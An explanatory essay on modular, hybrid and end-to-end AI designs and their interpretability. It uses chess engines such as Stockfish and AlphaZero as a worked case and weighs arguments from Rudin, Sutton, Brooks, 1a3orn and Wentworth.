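# Modular, hybrid and end-to-end AI systems, and what people lose when a neural network replaces parts they could read

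## How modular, hybrid and end-to-end systems work

An artificial intelligence system turns an input into an output, for example a camera image into a steering command or a chess position into a move. Engineers can divide that work among separate parts or train a single neural network to do all of it. A *module* is a part with a set job and a defined input and output, and an *interface* is the agreed form in which one module passes its result to the next. A *modular system* consists of modules joined by interfaces. Engineers train an *end-to-end learned system* as a whole on its final task, without specifying any intermediate results. Anything people fix before training, such as a rule, a formula or a division of labour, is *prestructured*. A *hybrid system* combines parts that people wrote, such as a search procedure, with trained parts.

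People can usually read the parts of a system they wrote but often cannot read the learned parts, and much of the dispute over these designs comes from this difference. *Interpretability* is how far people can work out why a system produced an output and what it would do in other cases. An *interpretability cost* is any loss in people's ability to explain, predict or check a system when a learned part replaces a readable one. A *performance cost* is the strength, accuracy or computing power that engineers give up to make a system more interpretable. Chess engines are useful for studying both costs because programmers replaced readable parts with learned ones and could measure the change in strength.

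### The two jobs of a chess engine

A chess engine is a program that receives a position and returns a move. The basic design comes from the mathematician Claude Shannon, whose paper *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) pointed out that perfect play is possible in principle. A machine could follow every legal move and reply to the end of the game, then work backwards from the results. But with about 30 legal moves a turn and 40 moves a side, there are some 10¹²⁰ continuations. A machine that checked one per microsecond would take more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

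So an engine has to stop early, and that leaves it with two jobs. The *search* runs through moves and replies to some limited depth. The *evaluation function* gives a score to each position where the search stops. Shannon offered a sample evaluation function that compares the two sides term by term:

score = sum over all terms of weight × (White's count − Black's count)

A queen is worth 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. The king is worth 200, so that its loss outweighs everything else on the board. Each doubled, backward or isolated pawn subtracts half a point from its side's total, and each legal move adds a tenth of a point. Suppose White has an extra knight, two fewer pawns, one more doubled pawn and five more legal moves. The score is 3 − 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = +1, and anyone can see how much each term contributed.

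This is a *handcrafted evaluation*, a sum of named chess terms that people wrote. Stockfish, an open-source engine and perennial champion, long used a much longer one. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists Stockfish's terms as of 2016, including king safety, trapped pieces, pawn structure and the bishop pair. People chose the terms, but they set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning.

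Such a sum only makes sense in a quiet position. If White has just captured a queen and Black is about to recapture, the formula puts White nine points ahead because it doesn't account for the recapture. Engines therefore play out pending captures and checks before they apply the formula.

### Alpha-beta search on a small tree

Shannon illustrated the search with a tree of three possible moves for White, each with three possible replies. White's moves score +1, −7 and −6. The nine scores below are illustrative, but they produce the same three values.

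| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Value if Black replies best |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1, +4, +6 | +1 |
| B | −7, +2, +3 | −7 |
| C | +5, −6, +8 | −6 |

High scores favour White, so Black picks the lowest number in each row, and White picks move A, the row whose lowest number is highest. This rule is called *minimax*, and in its basic form it needs all nine scores.

*Alpha-beta search* reaches the same choice with six scores instead of nine. It scores the three replies to A and records that White can already count on +1. At B, the first reply scores −7. Black is free to choose that reply, so B is worth −7 at most, and the search skips the other two. At C, the first reply scores +5, which rules nothing out. The second scores −6, which is below +1, so the search skips the third. "Alpha" is the name for the score White has already secured, and "beta" is the name for the matching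 limit on Black's side.

The saving grows quickly with depth. With 36 moves a turn, a search four half-moves deep has about 1.7 million final positions. Alpha-beta examines about 2,600 of them if the best move is always listed first, and all of them if the order is bad enough. So programmers use a great deal of chess knowledge to guess which moves to try first.

Alpha-beta search is also proven to return the same value as a full minimax search to the same depth. The proof holds for any evaluation function, so engineers can replace that module without losing the guarantee. Working engines give up some of this guarantee for speed. As Silver and colleagues describe, Stockfish also cut branches based on assumptions that usually hold in chess, for example that passing would be worse than making a move.

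### Neural networks, training and transformers

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula, arranged in layers. The first layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers called parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple step such as replacing negative sums with zero, and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same. Programmers choose the layers and then find the parameters by training the network.

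For that the programmers define a *loss*, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. *Gradient descent* works out, for each parameter, in which direction a small change would lower the loss. It moves all the parameters slightly that way and repeats with new examples. AlphaZero, the program that Silver and colleagues built at DeepMind, had this loss:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

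Here z is the result of a game (+1, 0 or −1) and v is the result the network predicted from a position in that game. If the network predicted +0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training pushes the prediction upwards. The second term pulls p, the network's probabilities for each move, towards π, the share of search effort spent on each move. The third keeps the parameters θ small. AlphaZero started from random parameters, with no values supplied for pieces such as the knight, and trained for 700,000 steps on 44 million games against itself.

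A *policy network* estimates which moves are worth playing, and a *value network* estimates who is likely to win. AlphaZero combines the two in one network with two outputs.

Language models and the strongest recent chess networks are *transformers*, which repeat one kind of layer many times. A transformer splits its input into units called tokens. In each layer, every token draws information from the others through *attention*, a weighted average whose weights depend on the tokens' contents and positions. In a language model, the tokens are fragments of text. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a chess transformer whose tokens are the 64 squares of the board. A bishop's square can therefore draw information from squares along its diagonals, however far away they are.

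People often call such a network a *black box*, meaning a system whose inputs and outputs they can see but whose internal workings they cannot follow. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, object that the term is not quite right, and they have a point, since anyone with the file can inspect every parameter and the arithmetic is well understood. But people don't know how the millions of numbers relate to the concepts they care about. In Shannon's formula that relation is clear, because each coefficient belongs to a named feature.

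### Monte Carlo tree search

Alpha-beta search must examine every move it cannot rule out. *Monte Carlo tree search*, in the form that AlphaZero uses, concentrates on the moves a neural network favors. It builds a tree of positions through many short simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position the tree does not yet contain. The network scores that position, and the search includes the score in the running average for each move along the path, from the perspective of the player making that move.

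At each step the pass takes the move with the highest total of two quantities, in the standard form

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average score so far, P is the policy network's probability for it, N is the number of passes through the position, n is the number that took this move, and c is a constant. Take c = 1 and N = 100. A favourite with P = 0.6, Q = 0.10 and 80 visits totals about 0.17. A neglected move with P = 0.1, Q = 0.15 and 5 visits totals about 0.32, so it is ahead in the queue for the next pass. If the move disappoints, its average falls and the visits dry up. At the end the engine plays the move with the most visits.

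The two searches also treat errors differently. Minimax passes a single extreme score up the tree, so one bad misjudgement by the evaluation can decide the move. Averaging lets errors cancel out, and Silver and colleagues suggest that this may be why their search worked well with a neural network. AlphaZero also relied on far fewer positions, searching 80 thousand a second in 2017 while Stockfish searched 70 million. Stockfish 18 exceeds 500 million a second on the best hardware.

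### Five systems on the range

The table sets out five ways to get from a position to a move, with the most prestructured first.

| System | Search | Scoring of positions | What people fixed | What training supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine with handcrafted evaluation | Alpha-beta | Sum of named chess terms | Search, terms, many weights | Some weights |
| Stockfish today | Alpha-beta | Small neural network | Search, form of the network's inputs | The network's parameters |
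| Leela Chess Zero with search | Monte Carlo | Large neural network | Rules, search, board encoding | Move probabilities and scores |
| Leela's network alone | None, or one move ahead | The same network | Rules, board encoding | Everything from position to move |
| Language model | No separate procedure | No separate score | Layers, division of text into tokens | Everything else, including the rules of chess |

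Stockfish moved from the first row to the second by changing one module. In August 2020 its developers added a network called *NNUE* (efficiently updatable neural network), which saves time by recomputing only what a move has changed. The old handcrafted evaluation and the new one both took a position and returned a number to the same alpha-beta search, and a true/false setting switched between them. A shared interface like this makes a module easy to replace. For a while the engine used both evaluations. The developers removed the handcrafted one in July 2023, according to the encyclopedia entry *Stockfish (chess)*.

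Stockfish today is therefore still modular but not fully readable, because people cannot interpret the part that scores positions. A programmer can still print the score of any position the search reached, but the score no longer comes with the breakdown into king safety and pawn structure that the old sum provided.

Leela Chess Zero is a volunteer project that publicly reproduced AlphaZero's method. Its parts are more tightly joined than Stockfish's because the search uses the network to choose moves, and training then adjusts the network to match the search's results. Its documentation also describes two modes that play without a search tree. "Policyhead" runs the network once and plays the move with the highest probability. "Valuehead" scores the position after each legal move and plays the move with the best score, which is arguably still a search, one move deep. Play without the tree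 is weaker, but still strong.

Leela's network alone is the closest thing in chess to an end-to-end system, but even it relies on structure that people supplied. The program gives the network a board with the squares already arranged and considers only legal moves. *UniMaia* (2026) contrasts this with language-only chess models, which lack this structure. Nothing in the design of a language-only model guarantees a legal move. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the moves of a game as text and had it continue. They left out GPT-4 because an earlier test had found that it struggled to finish a full game without breaking the rules.

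The ordering is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. According to the release notes for Stockfish 19, its network trained on hundreds of billions of positions that a Leela network had scored, so Leela's output now shapes Stockfish's. A language model is also part of a hybrid system while it is using a chess engine as a tool.

### Elo ratings and tablebases

Chess has two measuring instruments that make it unusually useful as evidence. The *Elo* scale rates playing strength from results. A player rated A has an expected score against a player rated B of

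1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

where a win counts one and a draw half. A lead of 100 points means about 64 percent, 200 points 76 percent, and 400 points 91 percent. As a guide to the numbers, *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) puts an intermediate player in the US Chess Federation at about 1200 and a local champion at about 2100.

Ratings earned against different pools of players are not comparable. Ruoss and colleagues entered the same 270-million-parameter network on Lichess, a free chess site, where it earned a rating of 2895 against humans and 2299 against other programs. Draws also distort ratings, because when strong engines draw most of their games, a real difference in quality produces only a small difference in rating.

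A *tablebase* is a complete table of the correct result for every position with a small number of pieces. Shannon considered such a "dictionary" for the whole of chess but dismissed it because there are roughly 10⁴³ positions. A table for a few pieces is feasible. A program builds it by working backwards from the checkmates, marking each position from which one side can force a known win, until it finds no more. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof announced free access on Lichess to a table for all positions with up to seven pieces, including kings. The free table for eight pieces is only partial, and the part that Lichess announced in *Op1* already takes up 63 tebibytes. Within its range, a tablebase gives exact results without using an evaluation function.

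### Explaining, predicting and verifying

People who say they want to "understand" a system may want to explain one decision, such as why a chess program played a particular move. They may want to predict what the system will do in new cases. Or they may want *verification*, which means showing that a system or one of its outputs has a stated property, by proof or by exhaustive or independent checking. Rudner and Toner complain that researchers use words such as "transparency", "reliability" and "verifiability" loosely or interchangeably. In chess, it is easy to find a move that people can explain, predict or verify, but for which they can't do the other two.

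One way to explain a network's move is to change the position and see whether the network still prefers that move. In a computer tournament game against Stockfish, Leela pushed a pawn to b4 and trapped White's rook on b3. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, tested a related network on the position, and it gave b4 a probability of 37 percent, more than any other move. When they removed the white pawn on b2, without which the trap no longer works, the probability of b4 fell below 5 percent and a rook move became the most likely. That is decent evidence that the network favored b4 because of the trap, though removing a pawn changes other things too. The test doesn't show whether the network would find a similar trap for a knight on the other side of the board, or whether b4 is sound. Leela won the game, but the related network estimated that a draw was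 the most likely result, at 54 percent.

*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes the same gap outside chess. Its example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. A method that highlights the label shows what drove this output, but not why the model relies on labels. Researchers could explain the mistake, and predict others like it, once they had found units inside CLIP that respond both to pictures and to written words. A *feature* is a direction or unit inside a network that responds to one recognisable thing, and *mechanistic interpretability* is research that explains a trained network by identifying the internal parts and steps that cause its outputs. Kästner and Crook expect such research to help predict what models do as well as explain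 it.

A network can also predict a decision without explaining it. Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues trained on human games from Lichess, takes a chess position and both players' ratings and estimates which move the human will choose. It predicted the actual move in 57.1 percent of 884,049 test positions. If a weak player is about to give away a queen, the correct prediction is that blunder. Maia-3 gives no reason for it, and because the move is bad, nobody can verify the prediction by checking the move's merit. Networks can predict chess engines in the same way. Ruoss and colleagues trained a large network to predict Stockfish's scores, but the predictions don't show how Stockfish arrives at those scores.

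A chess tablebase can verify that a move wins without explaining the move or predicting what an engine will play. If it marks a move in a seven-piece ending as winning, the win can be forced against every defence. Some of these wins take hundreds of moves, and strong players cannot say what many of the moves are for. Where four moves win, the table marks all four, and an engine may play any of them, or a fifth that gives up the win.

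## The case for building AI from parts that people understand

Some engineers and safety researchers want AI systems to consist mainly of modules that people designed, or can at least read. They give four arguments, each based on different evidence, so a person can accept one and reject the others.

### Restricting how a system is built

Security engineers have a rule of thumb that people who want to make something both complex and secure should restrict how they build it. Building it by whatever method works and trying to secure it afterwards tends to go badly. If a programmer writes software in a formal language, using simple patterns, proving it secure can be fairly easy. Someone who downloads an unknown binary (a program in machine instructions, without its source code) may be unable to prove even that it has no backdoor.

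A programmer can sometimes guarantee that a program stops by limiting its inputs, even when no one has proved that it stops for every input. One such program takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. From 5 it goes to 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The Collatz conjecture is that this happens from every starting number, and ProofAtlas, a site for computer-checked mathematics, still listed it as open in September 2026. The site does carry a proof that at least a fixed share of starting numbers reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps from a start at n, but that is little use to an engineer who needs the program to stop every time. However, computers have checked that every starting number up to 2⁷¹ reaches 1, so the program is certain to stop if the programmer accepts only starting numbers below 2⁶⁴.

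On this view, a trained network resembles the binary. Gradient descent set GPT-3's 175 billion parameters to lower a loss, and nothing in the procedure restricted it to networks that people can prove things about. *Cognitive Emulation*, a proposal from the AI company Conjecture, takes the opposite approach with the design rule "Minimize Magic", where magic means algorithms that develop inside black boxes and that nobody has insight into. Conjecture proposed breaking human reasoning into explicit steps and building specific modules for them.

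This kind of readability may never have been available. Byrnes (2025), in *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, considers a fact such as "tires are usually black". If programmers write such facts into the source code, they also need to include exceptions, such as muddy tires and tires of other colors, and the code grows too long for anyone to read. If a learning algorithm finds the facts instead, people can read the algorithm but may not be able to read what it learned. A defender can reply that a proof doesn't require anyone to read every fact, since a program can check a database with a billion entries if they are in a known format. But this requires a learning algorithm that produces such a format and still performs well. According to *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal*, Conjecture had explained little about how to build its system beyond separating small modules and making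 their communication readable.

Some systems already have guarantees that follow from how they are built. Alpha-beta search provably returns the same value as a full minimax search, and a single pass through a transformer always ends because the number of layers is fixed. But the guarantees people most want are about behaviour, such as that a model will never help someone build a weapon, and these are hard to state as theorems, let alone prove. A capable system built from parts people understand, with a proven property of this kind, would be strong evidence for restricting how AI is built. If researchers learned to prove such properties of ordinary trained networks, there would be much less reason for the restriction.

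### Interfaces where people can check and repair

People can inspect, test and stop a module's result at an interface. In *Beyond Monolithic Models*, Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026) propose such a checkpoint, which they call a *symbolic seam*. Each message that crosses it is a *typed boundary object*, whose fields, permitted values and meaning the engineers have declared in advance. Their example is an office assistant that answers questions, drafts tickets and starts workflows under company rules. When an employee asks it to buy something, it might produce the following object (the values are illustrative).

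| Field | What engineers declared | Value in this request |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Purchase, refund or access | Purchase |
| Amount | 0 to 50,000 euros | 4,200 |
| Approver | A staff number or "none" | None |
| Confidence | 0 to 1, accurate on average | 0.93 |

The last field is there because learned modules make mistakes. Engineers can declare a statistical property, for instance that about 93 percent of the requests marked 0.93 are correct, and test it over many requests. In simplified form, a seam does this:

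(boundary object, rules version v) → (boundary object, status, trace)

Suppose version 7 of a company's purchasing rules requires an approver for any purchase above 1,000 euros. If a request arrives without one, the check at the seam between modules blocks it, and the trace records the rule version and the evidence for the decision. If the company later raises the limit to 5,000 euros, engineers issue version 8, rerun the tests at that seam and can go back to version 7 if something breaks. With an end-to-end system, they might have to retrain the model and test all of it again, because changing one behaviour can disturb others.

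A seam can't catch every error. If the language model misread an invoice for 42,000 euros as 4,200, the object would have the right form but contain the wrong amount. Schuler and colleagues accept that the reasoning after a seam may still be incomplete, and that the seam guarantees only that people can check the declared interface.

A small traffic-sign system gives some evidence that modules help people locate faults. In *Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models*, Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues trained separate networks to recognise single concepts, such as a red border, a triangle or the digit 5. A simple rule then chose the German traffic sign whose list of concepts matched best. Before training the networks, they compared the lists and found that a Yield sign differed from most triangular warning signs only in having no symbol. If a network missed the symbol, the system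 would read a warning as Yield. The researchers split "triangle" into "pointing up" and "pointing down", which raised the number of differences from one to three. When they then added random errors to the concepts, the system recognised Yield signs much more reliably than before.

The researchers also retrained four weak modules on extra images from other countries and left the other modules alone. Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 97.66 to 97.83 percent. They gave no result for a single network trained end to end on the same task, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy they lost by using modules. Traffic signs are also an especially favorable case, because people designed them from a few shapes, colors and symbols.

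Modules may also make a system easier to edit. Changes to a network's parameters often have side effects. *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target* argues that a channel used only for communication between two components should be a more predictable place to intervene. But splitting a system up doesn't by itself make it readable. One critic of *Cognitive Emulation* objected that designers have to demonstrate interpretability for each architecture, and that a system isn't interpretable just because it outputs plans.

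A fair test would apply the same rule changes and module swaps to a modular system and an end-to-end system. Schuler and colleagues suggest measuring how far each change spreads, how much work it takes to recheck the system and how often interfaces break. If changes behind an interface kept causing failures elsewhere, most of the argument for modular systems would fail.

### Goals kept apart from knowledge

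Nobody could read everything a very capable system knows, and some of it might be beyond human understanding, but a description of its goals could be much shorter. If designers put the goals, the knowledge of how the world works (the *world model*) and the planning in separate modules, people could leave most of the world model unread and still know the system's goals.

A simple chess engine shows the appeal of this approach. Shannon's design keeps its goal in the evaluation function, so if a programmer flips the sign of the score, the same search will choose moves aimed at losing, on the assumption that the opponent is trying to lose too. The rules of chess stay the same. The knowledge that decides which moves to try first now favors the wrong moves, but in a plain alpha-beta search this only slows the engine down.

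*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of safety proposals that make a similar separation. A world model describes how the system's surroundings behave, a safety specification defines what the system must not do, and a verifier produces a proof that the system complies, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. For a warehouse robot, the specification might be that the arm must not hit a person with more than a certain force.

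The guarantee holds only for the world that the model describes. If the model assumes that people stay behind a yellow line, the proof no longer applies once someone steps over it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* therefore requires the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, though not to describe everything, and to err on the side of caution where feasible. People would then have to check parts of the world model as well as the goals. For example, they would have to check what the model counts as a person, because that determines whom a rule about "people" protects.

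### Models that people can read from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that organisations should use models that are interpretable from the beginning for decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. The common alternative is to keep a black-box model and train a second model to explain it. If the second model matched the first perfectly, nobody would need the first. If it agrees 90 percent of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the people affected can't tell whether theirs is.

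An explanation can also match all of a model's predictions but give false reasons for them. A model might predict rearrest from age and criminal history without using race. In the American data that Rudin worked with, both correlate with race, so a second model could reproduce many of the predictions using a rule about race. A judge would then read that the model predicted a man's rearrest because he is black, although the original model didn't use race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica may have made this mistake when it analysed COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use for bail and parole.

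She compares COMPAS with three rules for predicting arrest within two years. The rules predict an arrest if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- of any age with more than three prior offences.

On data from Broward County, Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Longer forms are also more likely to contain errors. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

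The comparison is good evidence against COMPAS, but it doesn't favour handmade models over learned ones. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that it would apparently be interpretable if its owner published it. A learning algorithm called CORELS found the three rules. It looks for the list of rules with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, a rule stays in the list only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point, so λ sets how much accuracy the designers will give up for a shorter model. Finding the best rule list is computationally hard in general, but CORELS found it in less than a minute for the Broward County data.

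Rudin denies that readable models have to be less accurate, particularly where the data consist of meaningful features such as age and number of arrests. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret the results, it found errors in the data and false assumptions, and fixing those improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm would have. She accepts that interpretability is harder to define for images, and that some high-stakes task may require a black box, though she hadn't encountered such a task.

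Others hold that any capable model of a complicated task would be equally hard to read. One of Rudin's policy proposals would help settle this, at least for high-stakes decisions, by requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. If black boxes remained much more accurate after serious attempts to improve the interpretable methods, that would count against her view.

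### Why efficient systems blur their modules

The arguments from interfaces and goals assume that each part does only its stated job. The main objection is that efficiency favors parts that mix jobs. A world model that has to serve any possible goal must keep every distinction that might matter. A world model for one goal can be smaller, but then its categories reflect preferences. If a delivery robot sorts objects into "avoid" and "ignore", its description of the street already contains part of its goal.

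Joint training also tunes the planner to particular goals, because the training signal passes from those goals back to the planner. For example, if a programmer flipped the sign of AlphaZero's value output, its move probabilities would still be the ones it learned from searches for winning moves. The search would therefore try winning moves first, and with only a few passes it might never find a good way to lose.

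*Orthogonality is expensive* argues that agents that learn what to do directly from rewards, without a separate world model and planner, do much of the heavy computation during training instead of planning afresh at each decision. However, behaviour that works well under one reward may work very badly under another. *Decomposing Agency* divides agency into goals, planning, awareness of the situation and the capacity to act. A comment on it argues that parts that adapted to each other should outperform parts chosen separately. Schuler and colleagues also concede that end-to-end training can perform better because it exploits connections between components.

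A module's label can also be wrong. *General agents need world models* proves that any agent that does well enough on a sufficiently varied set of simple tasks must have learned a model of its environment, even if its designers didn't give it one. With enough training, a module labelled "planner" could therefore contain a second world model that nobody thought to inspect.

Defenders reply that engineers can train the modules separately, as Heidemann and colleagues did, so that no training signal crosses the interface. Engineers can also write the planner by hand and train only the evaluation, which is roughly what Stockfish's developers do. Either choice may reduce performance. That is easier to accept when scoring defendants for bail than when racing other companies to build the most capable AI, and *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* questions whether anyone could finish a modular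 system before that race is over.

Researchers can measure how far the modules blur together. They could replace a system's goal module, leave everything else alone and compare it with a system trained for the new goal from the start. If the two did about equally well, the goals were separate from the rest of the system. If the old goal still influenced the system's behavior, people could not have learned what the system would do by reading its goal module.

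A safety module that engineers add to a finished AI can be much less capable than the AI, because judging can take much less ability than doing. A module that blocks unapproved purchases couldn't run a purchasing department, and a short program can check proofs that it could never find. This helps answer the same objection when it is made about safety modules: if one were safe and able to judge everything the AI did, people could put it in charge and throw the rest away. But the answer only works where someone can write down what is acceptable, which is easy for a spending limit but not for a ban on manipulating people.

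## The case that opacity comes from the task and not from neural networks

People who argue for readable parts assume that a system built from them could still do the job. Several writers doubt this for broad tasks. They argue that a model of nearly everything people write about would be hard to read in any form, and that people wrongly blame neural networks for a difficulty that comes from the task.

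### The bitter lesson and Brooks's reply

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), describes a pattern that recurs in field after field over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Then progress levels off, and eventually a general method that uses much more computation overtakes the program. Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computation. Researchers who treat their computing power as fixed can improve a program only by adding knowledge, but within a few years they have far more power, and search and learning use it best.

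In the 1970s, for example, speech recognition programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical programs that did much more computation. Computer vision researchers wrote programs that looked for edges and standard shapes, until networks that learned their own detectors did much better. Sutton also cites chess and Go. In 2021, *Does it appear “building in how we think” works*, part of AI100, Stanford's long-running study of AI, repeated the chess example and stated that championship programs contained no chess-specific strategies. That was too strong, since Stockfish still had its handcrafted evaluation at the time.

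All of this concerns performance, but Sutton's explanation for it also bears on opacity. He thinks the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex". Space, objects and other agents are part of an endlessly complex outside world, so in his view people should build in only the methods for discovering that complexity. If he is right, anything short enough for people to write will leave out most of what a broad task requires. The history supports this only indirectly. Learned knowledge beat handwritten knowledge, but the contests rewarded accuracy, so the results give little evidence about whether learned knowledge could also take a readable form.

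The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He points out that the networks behind the successes in vision are convolutional, so they apply the same small detectors at every position in an image. People designed them that way so that a network would recognise a cat in the corner just as it does in the middle. Learning this from examples would take many orders of magnitude more computation. Brooks also describes a driving network that mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person would do that, because stop signs are red. He argues that engineers who fix the mistake with a huge set of labelled images are still building in their knowledge through the labels. He wants researchers to count everything a method uses, including human design, data and electricity.

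Six years later Brooks conceded that speech and vision systems improved radically when researchers dropped their explicit models of speech sounds and edges, but he listed a lot of engineering that remained. Speech systems commonly cut the sound into frames of about 25 milliseconds and split it into frequency bands, using techniques engineers had developed for sending voices over telephone lines. A language model receives text already divided into tokens. English needs roughly 50,000 different tokens, and GPT-3 turns each one into 12,288 numbers. The language example is weaker evidence of human engineering, since an algorithm picks the tokens and learns the numbers from text.

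Brooks is right that people still design much of the system, but the parts he lists don't let us read what the network has learned. An engineer who knows that a network is convolutional knows that it treats all positions alike, but not what its detectors respond to. His examples do show that built-in structure can help a learner. One commenter on *A Better Lesson* described this as encoding knowledge that rules out incorrect solutions without ruling out correct ones.

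### From brains to matrices to text

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argues in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) that a more readable kind of system than neural networks probably doesn't exist. Critics of neural networks often call them "giant inscrutable matrices" (a matrix is a table of numbers, here the parameters) and conclude that researchers should look for such a system.

1a3orn begins by arguing that every general intelligence we know of is *connectionist*, meaning it consists of a very large number of simple, similar units connected to each other. Humans became smarter by growing larger heads, even though this made childbirth dangerous. Flying animals can't carry the extra weight, so they might pack smaller neurons into the same space. Programmers spent decades on specialised systems for translation, transcription and image classification, and connectionist programs overtook those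 systems in a few years. 1a3orn accepts that this isn't proof, but asks anyone who disagrees for a prediction from their own theory.

The evidence from animals is weaker than it looks because intelligent animals inherited neurons from distant common ancestors. Evolution mostly refined that one material instead of trying many. The evidence from programmers is better because they tried other designs and had good reason to want them to work. Some mixed designs have also succeeded. The AI100 panel describes Dr. Fill, a program that combined deep learning, classical AI and knowledge about crosswords to win the 2021 American Crossword Puzzle Tournament. But crosswords are a narrow task, and the AI100 panel wrongly suggested that deep learning's dominance might be ending.

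1a3orn then argues that matrices are the easiest connectionist systems to inspect. Neurons in a brain fire at different times, which makes cause and effect hard to trace, and measuring the strength of even one connection can take a lot of work. An artificial brain that stored its parameters in physical components would have the same drawback. With a matrix in a computer file, a researcher can copy the whole system, stop it at any layer, change one number and run it again. This seems correct, but the argument only compares kinds of system that people already know how to build, and the critics are asking for a new kind.

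The last step concerns the subject matter. Researchers have worked out completely how some small networks do simple tasks. In larger ones they have found neurons for ideas as specific as Pokémon or Catholicism. So matrices as such don't prevent understanding. What sets the large language models apart is that they trained on text about everything, and 1a3orn asks whether any other kind of model would be simpler if it matched GPT-4's *perplexity* on that text. Perplexity is a measure of how well a model predicts text:

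perplexity = 2^(average of −log₂ p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. To lower its perplexity, a model has to learn geography, etiquette, arithmetic and whatever else affects which word comes next. 1a3orn therefore predicts "with high confidence" that any model that predicts text as well as transformers do will be very hard to interpret at first.

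Sutton disputes part of this. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models mimic people, who have a model of the world, and that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Even if he is right, their contents are hardly simpler, because what people say depends on what they know about the world. Sutton also expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, but by his account, what those systems learned would be endlessly complicated too.

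A more serious weakness is that the argument shows only that the contents must be large, and they might still be orderly. 1a3orn compares the critics to an astronomer in 1600 who looks at Tycho Brahe's vast tables of observations and calls the movements of the stars inscrutable, shortly before Kepler finds his laws in those same tables. But Kepler succeeded because a few short laws described the data, and no short law covers both the usual color of tires and the custom of not wearing white after Labor Day. The comparison is therefore encouraging mainly for the parts of a model that follow a regular rule.

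### The sprinkler diagram without its labels

The alternatives to neural networks may also be less readable than they look. John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, takes a standard example from the work of Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of cause and effect. The season affects how often it rains and how often people run the sprinkler. Rain or the sprinkler can make the sidewalk wet, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. With letters for the five nodes of this diagram, the model is

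P(A, B, C, D, E) = P(A) · P(B|A) · P(C|A) · P(D|B, C) · P(E|D)

where P(B|A), for example, is the probability of each value of B given the value of A. Wentworth points out that the same mathematics could describe how well someone sleeps.

| Node | Sprinkler model | Sleep model |
|---|---|---|
| A | Season | Season |
| B | Sprinkler | Room temperature |
| C | Rain | Exercise |
| D | Wet sidewalk | Sleep quality |
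| E | Slippery sidewalk | Productivity the next day |

If someone replaced the names with random strings, the program would behave exactly as before, but a reader would no longer know what it was about. For Wentworth, interpretability is all about connecting the parts inside a model to things in the world. In the sprinkler diagram, a person made that connection by writing the labels, and nothing in the mathematics tests whether the labels are correct.

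The labels are more likely to mislead once a program learns the numbers from data. A node labelled "rain" might come to track cloudy days instead, and its label wouldn't change. A researcher who wants to know what the node tracks has to run the same kind of tests as for an unlabelled neuron. Wentworth sees an advantage in neural networks here, since their neurons have no names that people could mistake for knowledge.

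But even if the names in the diagram were random strings, the arrows would still show that A, B and C add nothing to a prediction of E once someone knows the value of D. This narrows down where to look when E goes wrong.

Several commenters mostly agreed with Wentworth but thought his title went too far, because readability comes in degrees. One gave the example of a task that takes N unlabelled parameters in a neural network and M in a probabilistic program, which states its assumptions as probabilities. The program is obviously easier to interpret if N is 5,000 and M is 5, but nobody can interpret either if N is a quadrillion and M is a trillion. The commenter expected general intelligence to need parameter counts more like the second pair.

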